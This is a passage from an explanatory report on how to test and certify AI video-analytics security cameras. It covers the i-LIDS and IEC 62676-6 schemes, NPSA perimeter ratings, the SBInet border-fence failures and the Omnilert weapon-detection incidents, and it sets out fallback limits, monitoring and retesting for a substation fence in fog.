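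Even a visibility limit of 500 metres may be too low for the far end of the stretch. A person 100 metres away in fog with 1,000 metres' visibility has the same contrast as a person 50 metres away in fog with 500 metres' visibility, but is only half as tall in the picture. The far end needs its own test walks in fog. Until these are done, the owner has no evidence that the cameras protect it in fog of any density.

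The team can also use the curve to check its artificial fog. It adds haze to the clear-air clips at settings that match the four visibilities and compares the detection rates with those from the walks. If the altered clips give 97% at 200 metres and the volunteers got 85%, the simulation makes detection too easy, perhaps because it leaves out the glow around the lamps. If the two curves agree, the team can use the clips as NRTK's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* suggests, to complement field data by showing where a model is most fragile. When the supplier sends a software update in July, the team can run the altered clips the same afternoon. A drop in the detection rates would be reason enough to reject the update or to repeat the walks when the fog returns, but if the rates are unchanged, the owner could install it provisionally.

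## Official test schemes for security video analysis

The substation's team could avoid some of this work if someone else had already tested the detector. Governments and standards bodies run test schemes, so a supplier may have a grade or certificate. Its value depends on which people, weather and cameras the testers used, and on how they scored the alarms.

### The i-LIDS library

In 2006, the British Home Office launched the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, or i-LIDS, a collection of security-camera footage for testing software that raises alarms from video. The user guide, the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), describes six scenarios:

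- **sterile zone:** a person enters the strip between two security fences, where nobody should be;
- **parked vehicle:** a vehicle stands in a no-parking zone for more than 60 seconds;
- **abandoned baggage:** somebody leaves a bag in an underground station and stays away for more than 60 seconds;
- **doorway surveillance:** a person goes in or out through a watched door;
- **new technologies:** people, swimmers or boats approach a site filmed by thermal cameras or under infrared lamps;
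- **multiple-camera tracking:** the software follows one person through the views of five cameras.

The sterile zone scenario is the most similar to the substation's fence. Actors in the footage approached in nine ways, including walking with a ladder, crawling, dragging themselves and rolling like a log. The footage also contains likely causes of unwanted alarms, such as rabbits, foxes, bats, insects on the camera, and shadows falling through the fence.

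Each scenario has three sets of footage. Manufacturers could use one to develop their software and another to measure its performance, but the Home Office kept the third secret for its own evaluations, so nobody could tune a system to it. According to the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* web page, which the government has since withdrawn, each event dataset has about 24 hours of footage. The Home Office filmed this footage to represent all the weather, times of day and scene densities expected in the scenario.

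The ground truth is an index that gives the start and duration of every event. It also records the time of day, the cloud cover, and whether there was rain, snow or fog. Like the label "rainy" on driving videos, these yes-or-no weather labels don't record severity, so "fog" could mean a visibility of 100 metres or 900.

### How the testers counted alarms

The testers played the secret footage into the system as a video signal and logged the start of each alarm. They ignored the first five minutes of every sequence. After that, the system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm. Repeated alarms within the ten seconds made no difference, but any later alarm counted as a false positive, the scheme's term for an alarm with no event to justify it. If the first alarm came 12 seconds after a person entered the zone, the testers therefore recorded both a miss and a false positive.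 When a system raised several false positives in quick succession, they logged only one every five seconds.

The substation's target also allows ten seconds, but the time is counted from when the intruder touches the fence. In the Home Office's sterile zone test, it is counted from when the person enters the zone. If someone takes ten seconds to reach the fence and the alarm comes five seconds later, the system meets the substation's target but fails the Home Office test.

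### The i-LIDS score

The score combines two shares. Recall, *R*, is the share of events that produce an alarm in time, which is the detection probability measured on this footage. Precision, *P*, is the share of alarms that are right. The formula is

*F*₁ = (*α* + 1)*RP* / (*R* + *αP*),

where *α* is the recall bias. If *α* is 1, recall and precision count equally, and a larger *α* gives recall more weight.

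The Home Office set *α* for two roles. In "operational alert", a guard deals with each alarm as it arrives. In "event recording", an alarm only marks a stretch of video for someone to examine later, so unwanted alarms do less harm.

| Scenario | *α* for operational alert | *α* for event recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile zone | 0.65 | 75 |
| Parked vehicle | 0.55 | 60 |
| Doorway surveillance | 0.5 | 24 |
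| Abandoned baggage | 0.35 | 35 |

In the Home Office's example, a parked-vehicle detection system for operational alert has a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.80. Its score is 1.55 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.55 × 0.80) = 0.496 / 0.84 = 0.59. Manufacturers needed a score of 0.7 on the footage they could buy to apply for an evaluation, so this system would not have qualified. The Home Office required a considerably higher score for a pass but never published the pass marks.

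The choice of role can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose that three imaginary systems process sterile-zone footage with 100 intrusions.

| System | Intrusions detected | False positives | *R* | *P* | Score for operational alert | Score for event recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| C | 95 | 855 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

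System B misses 20 intruders and system A misses only eight, yet B scores higher for operational alert because an *α* below 1 favours precision. This weighting suits a control room where guards get too many alarms, but an owner who mainly fears missing an intruder might well prefer A. System C scores 0.85 for event recording even though nine out of ten of its alarms are wrong.

A buyer therefore has to check which role a system passed in. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which took over CPNI's work in 2023, lists approved products in a catalogue. One entry, for version 5.0 of a Digital Barriers system, specifies "Sterile Zone + Event Recording". From that entry alone, the substation's owner couldn't assume that the system would suit a guard who has to respond at once.

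Precision also depends on how often the actors break in. System A had 92 correct alarms and 20 false positives, and the false positives came from about one day of footage. At that rate, the substation's 20 cameras would produce 400 false positives a day, 20 times the limit that CPNI advises for two kilometres of fence. The site might have only one real intruder a year. The figure of 400 could be too high, because the footage may contain more rabbits per hour than there are at an ordinary fence. System B had no false positives, but from one camera-day we can conclude only, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below about three per camera per day, or 60 for the whole site.

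### How i-LIDS aged

Manufacturers earned their i-LIDS classifications on uncompressed video, although many real systems analyse compressed video. In *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video*, Mahendrarajah (2011) tested a system that held the top classification on compressed sterile-zone clips. Stronger compression delayed the alarms, and detection did not fall linearly as compression increased. Mahendrarajah called the results preliminary, and the Home Office planned more trials.

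Under a ten-second rule, a two-second delay can turn a detection into a miss. If performance doesn't fall linearly as compression increases, the owner can't test two compression settings and estimate the results for those between them. The substation's detector receives compressed video, so an i-LIDS pass would leave the effect of compression untested.

Other criticism came from the trade. In an undated opinion piece, *How useful is the Home Office's i-LIDS video analytics tests*, Crouwell, the managing director of NW Systems Group, called i-LIDS the only globally recognised certification for video analysis. But he objected that the tests suited older CCTV systems and PC software, while manufacturers were moving to network cameras with built-in analysis. The testers supplied footage through a video cable, and a camera that analyses its own picture may have no socket for one.

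The Home Office stopped distributing the footage on 30 November 2014, but the British test house BRE continued to offer sterile-zone evaluations. According to BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, NPSA has since shut the programme down and planned to consult on a replacement until April 2025, but BRE does not name a successor.

### IEC 62676-6

An international standard, IEC 62676-6, now covers much of the same material. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published it on 18 February 2026. The full text is more than 200 pages long and is for sale, but IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026) has a free preview with the contents list, introduction, scope and bibliography.

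IEC separates what the software must recognise from the conditions in which it must work. "Core capability" means classifying objects and detecting simple activity, such as stopping, starting or moving in a certain direction. "Complex capability" means detecting scenarios made up of several activities, such as loitering, tailgating or an intrusion across a perimeter. "Degree of difficulty" means the operating stress under which testers measure either capability. IEC's examples include indoor and outdoor scenes, extreme weather, vibration, and objects that partly hide the target.

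For a red team, the degree of difficulty is the most useful of these ideas. It corresponds to the condition in a measurement target, and a supplier who states it must say where and when a claim such as "95% detection" applies. IEC has a table of environmental test scenarios and grading levels, and an annex that explains the criteria, with headings for night, cloud (including poor light and strong shadows), shake from vibration and wind, and obscuration.

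The preview doesn't define the levels, including how dark "night" is, how many pixels the picture moves under "shake", and what score earns which grade. Fog and rain have no heading of their own in the annex. They might count as obscuration or belong to the clauses on "tolerance to atmospheric interference", for which the preview gives only titles. Another clause is titled "Evaluation score threshold examples", which suggests that IEC may illustrate pass marks without fixing them. If so, two test houses could give the same system different grades.

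IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies. An owner who sees "graded to IEC 62676-6" on a data sheet should therefore ask which test house awarded the grade, at what difficulty level and against which thresholds.

The new IEC standard keeps much of i-LIDS. It uses the sterile zone and parked vehicle as example scenarios, and its bibliography includes the textbook from which the Home Office took its score. It also draws on national schemes in South Korea and China, and its list of Chinese test sequences runs to more than 40 pages. A supplier who has the test footage can tune a system to it, so the owner should also ask whether the test house kept some footage secret, as the Home Office did.

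The standard also includes a way around Crouwell's objection. One annex covers the use of an LED monitor as a test target, and another describes a demonstration in Busan, South Korea, that used an LED screen this way. By pointing a camera at a screen, testers can show every product the same footage and still test its real lens, sensor and built-in detector. But a screen is far dimmer than the sun, so footage of glare won't dazzle the camera as real sunlight can, and a screen can't put ice on the camera's front glass.

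SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the standard, records that the European committee CENELEC approved the text without changes on 25 March 2026. Europe's national standards bodies, including Britain's, must adopt it by 30 April 2027 and withdraw any conflicting standards by 30 April 2029. Adoption doesn't oblige anyone to have a camera tested, so an owner who wants a grade has to ask for one in the contract.

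### British ratings for perimeter sensors

NPSA also rates perimeter intrusion detection systems, a wider group that includes sensors on fences and underground. NPSA's *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes*, last updated in December 2023, describes a far longer test than i-LIDS, with trials of 250 to 254 days for most product types. Testers attack the perimeter to measure the detection rate and run a separate trial for the false alarm rate.

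The long trial is good for counting unwanted alarms. If a system raised none in 200 days, testers could be 95% confident that its rate was below 0.015 a day. But a 250-day trial that starts on 1 March ends in early November and misses most of the winter.

A product that passes is rated CLASS 1, 2 or 3 according to the ability of the attackers it can resist. Most tests of video software grade the difficulty of the scene instead. Rating by attacker fits a risk map with a column for what an intruder could choose or create. The rating is limited, however, because NPSA's testers do not attack the control panels and power supplies.

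A pass lasts two years. To renew it, the manufacturer gives a test house a list of changes, and the test house spends about two days judging whether they matter. If they don't, NPSA requires no new detection trials until the twelfth year. That may suit a vibration sensor whose design hardly changes, but a supplier might retrain a neural network several times a year. Nobody can tell from a list of changes whether the new version still detects a person crawling in the rain.

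The 2023 version of the scheme accepted new submissions only for sensors mounted on barriers, while the standards for other types were under review. The substation's owner could therefore look for a rated vibration sensor as a second layer of protection behind the cameras. NPSA doesn't advertise the ratings but shares them with the government and critical national infrastructure sites. The owner of a small substation outside that group, or of an ordinary warehouse, may not be able to see them.

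### The Buffalo airport test

From 7 to 11 March 2011, evaluators from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staged over 900 scenarios at Buffalo's airport to test a system of SightLogix thermal cameras. SightLogix announced that the TSA had confirmed "100% video analytic accuracy" and quoted a statement from the agency's final report that "every alarm instance was accurately reported".

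The phrase "every alarm instance" is ambiguous. It could mean that 900 independent intrusions produced 900 alarms, in which case the detection probability was at least 99.7% at 95% confidence. Few owners could afford a test that large. It could also mean that every alarm the system raised was correct, which describes precision and doesn't show how many intruders the system missed.

SightLogix's announcement omits the distances and the number of nuisance alarms a guard would have had to check, and it gives few details of the methods. Readers can't tell, for example, whether the evaluators crawled at the edge of the cameras' range or walked upright through the middle of the picture.

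All the scenarios took place within five days, so they may have shared similar conditions and count as far fewer independent trials. Early March in Buffalo is also usually cold, so the test could not measure how well the system works during thermal crossover on a summer evening.

Keeping the distances secret may be justified, since an intruder could use them to find where the cameras are weak. The Home Office's secret pass marks and NPSA's unadvertised ratings may also be justified for similar reasons. But a buyer who knows only that a system passed cannot compare the test with their own site. An agency could protect the airport and still help other buyers by publishing the kinds of movement tested, the weather and the number of nuisance alarms per camera per day, but not the camera positions.

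### Comparing a test with a site

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, set up a video analysis group in 2012 with members from eight countries, hoping to lay the basis for European standards. The group belonged to ERNCIP, a European network for protecting critical infrastructure. *Surveillance and video analytics* (van Rest, 2015), written for the group, lists factors that influence performance, including the weather and how it changes, light, the number of objects in view, the camera's distance and orientation, what it is mounted on, and compression. IEC cites the report in its bibliography.

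Van Rest uses morphological analysis, which describes a complicated situation by giving each factor a value. An operator can describe a site this way, look for test footage with the same description, and commission new footage if none exists. The method doesn't measure how much each factor matters, so the red team still has to find that out. But it makes the differences between a test and a site easy to see, as in this comparison of the i-LIDS sterile zone with camera 14.

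| Factor | i-LIDS sterile zone | Camera 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing person's height in the picture | 10% to 30% | About 6% at the far end |
| Fog | Present or absent | Visibility in metres, measured at the fence |
| Place | Between two fences | One fence, with open ground outside |
| Movement | Nine kinds, from walking to log rolling | The same, plus disguises such as a cardboard box |
| Picture | 704 × 576 pixels, uncompressed | 1,920 pixels wide, compressed |
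| Set-up | Manufacturer tunes the system to each test view | Installer sets up 20 cameras |

The person's height in the image may be the most important difference. On the substation's cameras, it drops below 10% of the frame height beyond about 56 metres, so nearly half of each stretch lies outside the range of the i-LIDS test. The open ground also matters because the system may have to ignore someone walking a dog outside a single fence, whereas any person in a sterile zone is an intruder.

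Van Rest also warns that video analysis is "not plug-and-play" and that adding it at the end of a project greatly reduces the chance that it will help. An owner may be tempted to add a certified detector late, because the certificate makes it look like a finished part.

### What a grade is worth to one owner

*Recognizing people and their activities in surveillance video* states that the performance of such software varies drastically from one surveillance scenario to another. According to the Joint Research Centre, infrastructure operators typically demand sufficient performance 24 hours a day, seven days a week. A single grade can't show that a system meets this demand, because it can hide a failure in fog, just as the coastal depot's yearly average can.

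The owner can still use a grade to estimate how good a system is before the first walk. Suppose every system on the market detects either 99% or 80% of intruders at a site like the substation, and call the 99% systems good. If half of ungraded systems and four out of five graded ones are good, the odds that a system is good are 1 to 1 without a grade and 4 to 1 with one. Each walk that produces an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so an ungraded system needs about seven successful walks to reach the 4 to 1 odds that a graded one starts with.

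With these invented figures, the grade would save the owner an evening's work. The grade is useful when choosing among ten suppliers, because the team can't stage walks for all of them and can probably drop any supplier whose system failed a fair official test. It is much less useful for the fog entry on the risk map. If the testers never measured visibility, the team still has to stage all of the 29 or more foggy walks that the target requires.

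The owner can learn more from a grade by asking the supplier for the report behind it. The Home Office gave manufacturers feedback on their systems' performance and deficiencies, so a supplier who went through i-LIDS may know how its system did in snow or against crawling actors. The owner should also check that the report covers the software version on offer, because if the supplier has retrained the detector since the test, the grade applies only to the earlier version.

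## Failures in service and the limits they call for

Once a system is in use, it may face weather and human behavior that its buyers didn't plan for. A red team can learn from the resulting failures by asking whether anyone could have foreseen them, whether anyone tested for them, and which control would have helped. Because almost any failure looks foreseeable in hindsight, a fairer standard is whether an ordinary mapping session that included the system's future users would probably have put the failure on the risk map.

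### Rain on the Arizona border

In 2005, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched a border security programme that included SBInet, a "virtual fence" of radars, cameras and ground sensors. Radar detected movement, and an agent then used a camera to see what had moved. We can't learn from SBInet how a neural network fails, because people interpreted the pictures, but the rest of the chain from the scene to the guard was similar to the substation's.

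The first stretch, Project 28, covered 28 miles of border in Arizona. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what went wrong in *Secure Border Initiative* (2008). DHS gave Boeing a $20.6 million order in October 2006 and about eight months to finish. Boeing put up the towers, radars and cameras on time, but the system was unusable. Boeing had chosen control software designed for dispatching police and could not get it to work with the sensors by the deadline. Rain set off the radars, and their data took too long to reach the command centre's screens.

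Boeing spent July to November 2007 on repairs, but in February 2008 the Border Patrol still reported poor camera images beyond five kilometres, about half the range it had expected. The shortfall was large, because a person at ten kilometres covers only a quarter as many pixels as one at five.

Both problems were foreseeable. Radar operators have known since the 1940s that rain returns echoes, and an engineer can estimate a camera's range from its lens and sensor before anyone builds a tower. But Boeing wrote the requirements with little input from the agents who would use the system. Programme officials told GAO that the timetable left no time to test whether the parts worked together before they went into the field. Operational testing checks a system where it will be used. The officials scheduled it for after final acceptance and did not plan to use the results to change Project 28.

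DHS accepted Project 28 on 22 February 2008 because Boeing had met the contract, although officials said the system had not fully met their expectations. Both can be true if the contract never required what the users needed. The most useful control would have been to test one complete tower in the rain and make payment for the rest depend on the result. Agents did say that Project 28 was still better than their old equipment.

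### Tests that changed as they ran

DHS planned to replace Project 28 with a new version, Block 1, starting with 53 miles of border. GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (2010) reports that system tests in the winter of 2008–09 found five serious defects, two of which involved bad weather. The radars produced false detections, and the towers swayed beyond tolerable limits. At five kilometres, a sway of a hundredth of a degree moves a camera's aim by about 87 centimetres, half the height of a person.

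Because of the test results, DHS postponed installing sensors on the towers near Tucson for about a month, and in May 2009 officials reported that they had fixed or worked around the five defects. But when GAO completed its audit, DHS researchers were still looking for ways to reduce false radar detections and improve camera images in bad weather.

Border Patrol agents tried Block 1 for a week from 27 March 2009, in weather that their report called "favorable". They found that its cameras had half the range of those on the mobile units they already used and significantly less than Project 28's, so the replacement had made a known weakness worse. Programme officials attributed some of the complaints to the agents' unfamiliarity with the system, but the Border Patrol replied that the agents had used the older systems and received two days of training. A week's trial in good spring weather also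 couldn't show how the system would perform in Arizona's summer storms.

GAO also found that testers departed from the written procedure in 72% of the test cases. Some changes were trivial, such as adding an instruction to click "OK", but others altered what the test could show. In one case, testers reduced the time and area that a radar scanned, ignored everything outside a small area, and recorded a pass. In April 2009, the programme office complained to Boeing that changes to the system tests appeared designed to pass the test rather than qualify the system. The border agency later conceded that the changes were excessive, but said that those to the system tests were largely procedural and did not affect what was verified.

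This happened even though the contractor's testers, its quality officer and a government witness generally signed off on each change before the testers made it. A better rule for the substation would treat any change to the route, the condition or the definition of failure as a new test. The original test would stay in the log as incomplete, and someone who doesn't benefit from a pass would have to approve the new one.

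The findings also never became a usable list of priorities. Testers recorded 1,333 defects between March 2008 and July 2009, and the number still open rose from 24 to 240. About 60% of the defects had no priority rating, so nobody could tell how many mattered.

GAO records that the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a reassessment of the whole programme in January 2010. Dark Reading's *GAO* (2010) reports that DHS cut off funding that March, pending the review. DHS cancelled SBInet in January 2011. Cost, delays and poor management contributed to the cancellation at least as much as weather did, and they also explain why nobody dealt with the rain earlier.

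### A missed gun in Nashville

Guns are harder for software to detect than people are, because guns are small and often hidden. On 22 January 2025, a pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another pupil dead in the cafeteria and then killed himself. The school's camera-based weapon detection system, made by Omnilert, raised no alarm. The school district said the gun was too far from the cameras for the software to recognise it.

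That limit follows from the geometry of the lens. If a corridor camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a 20-centimetre handgun held side-on spans about 19 pixels at ten metres and ten pixels at 20 metres. A hand around the grip hides part of it, and a gun in a bag or under a coat doesn't appear at all.

Participants in a mapping session would almost certainly have listed a gun too far from the camera, so this failure was foreseeable. It is unclear whether anyone had tested for it at Antioch. A test would be simple to arrange. With the building empty and the police informed, a staff member could carry a replica gun along every route from the entrances to the cafeteria while a colleague marks on a map each place where an alert arrives. If most of a route has no marks, the school can move or add cameras, and it knows where it must rely on locked doors and people.

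Lowering the confidence threshold might extend the range a little, but more phones, umbrellas and snacks would then count as guns.

### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

Nine months later, the same company's software raised an alarm about a pupil who had no gun. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a packet of crisps. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, he says about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him. They handcuffed and searched him, according to ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025).

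The school system's safety staff had already cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

- **7:04 p.m.:** Omnilert's software sends an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06:** two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it.
- **7:17:** the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
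- **7:23:** the first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The human check gave the right answer in two minutes, but that answer didn't reach the person who acted. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Fifteen people received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that anyone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message.

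An uncertain reading of one image had become a report of an armed person by the time officers set out. Each step left out some of the uncertainty. The message to the police could have conveyed that uncertainty by stating that software had raised the alert and whether anyone had confirmed it.

It is less clear what set off the software. A company spokesperson blamed the way the packet was lit and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the pupil's hand. The school needs to know which explanation is right, because a test with crisp packets would miss a problem with how the software interprets hand positions.

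The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", since it detects objects and takes no account of race. The grandfather of Allen, who is Black, disputes this. Ignoring race doesn't rule out bias, because a detector can still make more errors with dark-skinned hands or in poor light if its training images included few examples of either. To check for this, testers would have to film people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light, and compare the alert rates. The test wouldn't answer the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils.

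Unwanted alerts were foreseeable because the school system had already received thousands of them. Fewer than 1% of all alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. The rate per camera may still have been very low. If "thousands" means 3,000 over two years, the 9,500 cameras counted by the inspector general each produced an average of about one alert every six years. The school system would have received about four a day, nearly all of them unnecessary.

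Nobody seems to have tested what happens after a cancellation. The school system told investigators that it had trained principals before switching the software on, but it had no attendance records to prove this. Testers could have exposed the weakness in an afternoon by sending a test alert to everyone on the list, canceling it after two minutes, and seeing who still picked up the phone. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and training senior staff and police twice a year.

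A stronger control would be to send alerts to principals only after the safety staff have confirmed them, but in a real shooting this would cause a serious delay of up to two minutes. A compromise is to warn the principal at once and, if the alert is cancelled, replace the picture on the screen with the cancellation, so that anyone who looks for the picture sees that the alert was cancelled.

### Operating limits and what takes over

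Moving a camera or rewriting a message won't help in fog, so the substation's owner has to decide when to stop relying on the cameras and what will replace them. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. Operational technology is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the switches in a substation.

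At the substation, the performance curve gave a visibility limit of 500 metres. Below that, a patrol or a second sensor takes over, which also has to meet the owner's requirement of a response to at least 80% of intrusions.

A patrol alone probably can't catch 80% of intruders. If an intruder needs five minutes to cut through the fence and a guard passes each point once an hour, the chance that the guard arrives in that time is 5/60, or about 8%. To reach 80%, he would have to pass every six and a quarter minutes, driving round the two-kilometre fence at an average of 19 kilometres an hour, in fog, without stopping. Even then, an intruder who waited for him to go by would have time to get through. Irregular patrols are harder to exploit, but they don't change the average chance of catching someone by much.

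A vibration sensor on the fence does better because fog doesn't affect it. Suppose it detects 80% of intrusions. With visibility at 200 metres, the cameras detected 85% of the volunteers' walks. If the two miss intruders independently, both miss with a probability of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, so together they detect 97%. The guard acts correctly on 90% of alarms, which brings the response rate to 87%. At 100 metres' visibility, where the cameras detected half the walks, the same calculation gives 81%. That is too close to the limit, because if the cameras' true rate is 39%, the lower bound from the trial, the response rate falls to 79%.

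The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. An intruder with a ladder that doesn't touch the fence might avoid the vibration sensor, and in fog the camera would then be the only protection. The guard's 90% may not hold in fog either, because the clip may show only grey. In fog, the owner could therefore send the patrol to every vibration alarm without a visual check. This will waste some drives, though perhaps not many, since thick fog usually forms in calm air and wind is a common cause of vibration alarms.

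The test boards already provide a trigger for the fallback, a contrast reading of 46%, so the switch should not depend on the guard's opinion of the weather. If the reading can be wrong by three percentage points, the software should switch at 49% so that an error doesn't delay the fallback. As fog drifts, a reading that hovers around the trigger would repeatedly start and stop the fallback. The owner can avoid this by requiring a higher reading before returning to normal, such as 57% (a visibility of 700 metres) for half an hour.

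### Monitoring the cameras

The test boards monitor the view, but they can't show that the detector has stopped working. If a server freezes or an update is faulty, the detector may log no alarms even though the picture is perfect.

An unusually quiet log can indicate a failure, but only after several days. If a camera normally produces one nuisance alarm every two days, and these arrive independently, the chance of six days without one is e⁻³, or about 5%. With 20 cameras, some will go that long without an alarm by chance, so the owner must wait even longer before drawing a conclusion.

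The guard's nightly walk past the cameras gives an answer much sooner. If a working camera detects him 99% of the time, he should expect a miss about once every five nights across 20 cameras, so one miss doesn't prove a fault. He can walk past that camera again. If the two walks are independent, a working camera will miss both only once in 10,000 times.

Monitoring should also detect conditions that nobody has tested. CISA warns of model drift, in which a system loses accuracy because its input differs from its training data, and recommends defining safe operating bounds and logging inputs and outputs. At the substation, software could record the brightness, contrast and sharpness of each camera's picture every minute and compare them with the range in the test clips. The first snowfall would probably push the brightness outside that range. The owner would then know that the test results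 don't cover the current conditions, even if the detector still works well.

This method detects only changes in what it measures. A crawling intruder, or Marines under a cardboard box, would barely change the picture's brightness and sharpness.

### Human checking and its limits

A guard who reviews alarms can stop a false one before anyone draws a gun, but he can't correct a miss, because the software never alerts him to it. In Nashville the software raised no alert, so even a team of expert reviewers would have had nothing to review.

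Reviewing alarms also takes time. Suppose a gust sets off three alarms a minute for ten minutes, and the guard needs 30 seconds to review each clip. When the wind drops, he has reviewed 20 of the 30 clips. If an intruder sets off an alarm at that moment and it joins the end of the queue, the guard won't reach it for five minutes. That is long enough for the intruder to cut through the fence, so the response comes too late even though the guard has made no mistake.

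The owner can also set an operating limit on the number of clips waiting for review. If more than four are waiting, a second person starts reviewing or a patrol goes to the stretch with the most alarms. At 30 seconds per clip, a queue that long means a delay of over two minutes. Showing the newest clip first wouldn't solve the problem, because an older one might then wait all night.

CISA notes that mistaken alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. It also warns that people can rely on the AI so heavily that they lose the skill to manage without it. Both are likely at a site where a guard sees a real intruder about once every five years. The owner can keep him in practice, and measure how well he does, by adding recorded intrusions to his queue. Two a week would give about 100 results a year, enough to check whether he really acts correctly on 90% of alarms. During these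 tests, a colleague must be ready to call off the patrol before it leaves.

### When to test again

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. A later repair can leave the original problem in place. The circuit breakers on SBInet's radars kept tripping, so engineers added a way to reset them remotely, but GAO reports that power surges and sudden acceleration of the dish still occasionally made the system inoperable. Regression testing repeats a test after a change to check that the correction hasn't caused new problems.

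| Change | What may have gone wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New detector software | Weaker detection of some movements or in some weather | All altered and recorded clips before installation, then ten live walks |
| Moved or replaced camera | The alarm zone no longer matches the fence, or people appear smaller | Walks at the near end, middle and far end of the stretch |
| New compression or network settings | Lost detail or late alarms | Timed walks at the far end, during busy periods on the network |
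| New season | Low sun, leaves, insects, snow, or walls as warm as a jacket | Walks in the conditions that the last trial could not include |
| New guard or alarm procedure | Ignored alarms, or cancellations that nobody sees | One staged alarm that the guard should confirm and one that he should cancel |

Ten walks are enough to find a large drop in detection probability but not a small one. Suppose the team decides in advance to reject an update if two or more of the ten walks produce no alarm. If the update has reduced the detection probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the team will reject it 85% of the time, but if the probability has dropped only to 0.85, they will reject it 46% of the time. They will also reject about 9% of updates that leave detection at 0.95. The recorded clips are better for finding small changes, because the team can run both versions on hundreds of them and look at each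 clip where the results differ.

None of this works if the supplier can change the software without telling anyone. The contract should let the owner delay an update, test it and return to the old version. Delaying a security fix may leave the cameras open to attack, so the owner could install it at once and use the fallback until the walks are complete.

### What official guidance asks of operators

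CISA supports much of this in general terms. It wants operators to test AI first on dedicated test equipment, then in more realistic set-ups, and to put it into production only after sufficient testing elsewhere. Project 28 went into the field without a test of whether its parts worked together. CISA's principles also call for human oversight, fallback procedures, and plans for responding when an AI system fails or is attacked. Suppliers should disclose signs that their AI can act improperly, and operators should control when the AI's features are on or off.

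One recommendation that is especially useful for cameras is that operators should know what rates of false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of true positives. A buyer in Baltimore County who had asked about that comparison would have expected almost every alert to be wrong, and might have planned the cancellation message more carefully.

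The principles were not written with fog in mind, and they set no pass marks. Their worked example, a system for predicting generator failures, has numerical goals for success, including a 25% reduction in downtime, but requires only that mistaken alarms be "rare". An owner who copied that wording into a contract would have no measurable limit on mistaken alarms. A fence camera may not count as operational technology, although the definition in the principles includes physical access control. The advice suits a camera either way.

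DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk*, guidelines for critical infrastructure issued in April 2024, tells owners and operators to account for their own circumstances because the risks depend so much on context. DHS counts physical security, including surveillance systems, among the beneficial uses of AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the guidelines' advice on testing repeats precautions that federal agencies had suggested, such as validating data and models and having people monitor automated processes. A substation owner still has to decide how to validate a detection system for conditions such as fog at night.

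The guidelines drew on risk assessments that federal agencies had prepared for 16 infrastructure sectors and one subsector. GAO audited all 17 and found that none fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both the likelihood of an event and its impact. Only one identified likelihood at all. Ten did not match precautions to particular risks at all, and the other seven did so only in part. The agencies had 90 days to prepare the assessments and a DHS template that left these steps out. A revised template in August 2024 still didn't fully cover likelihood.

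Officials had a reasonable excuse for leaving out likelihoods, since there was little historical data on AI failures in these sectors. But they could have recorded how often the triggering conditions occur and left the other ratings blank. Without likelihoods, an operator can't use the list to decide whether to spend money on addressing fog or spiders.

DHS agreed with the audit and promised better guidance by 31 March 2025. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required the assessments and prompted the guidelines. Operators can still use the guidelines as advice. The December 2025 principles don't depend on that order, but they are explicitly voluntary, so neither document requires private substation owners to test cameras in fog.
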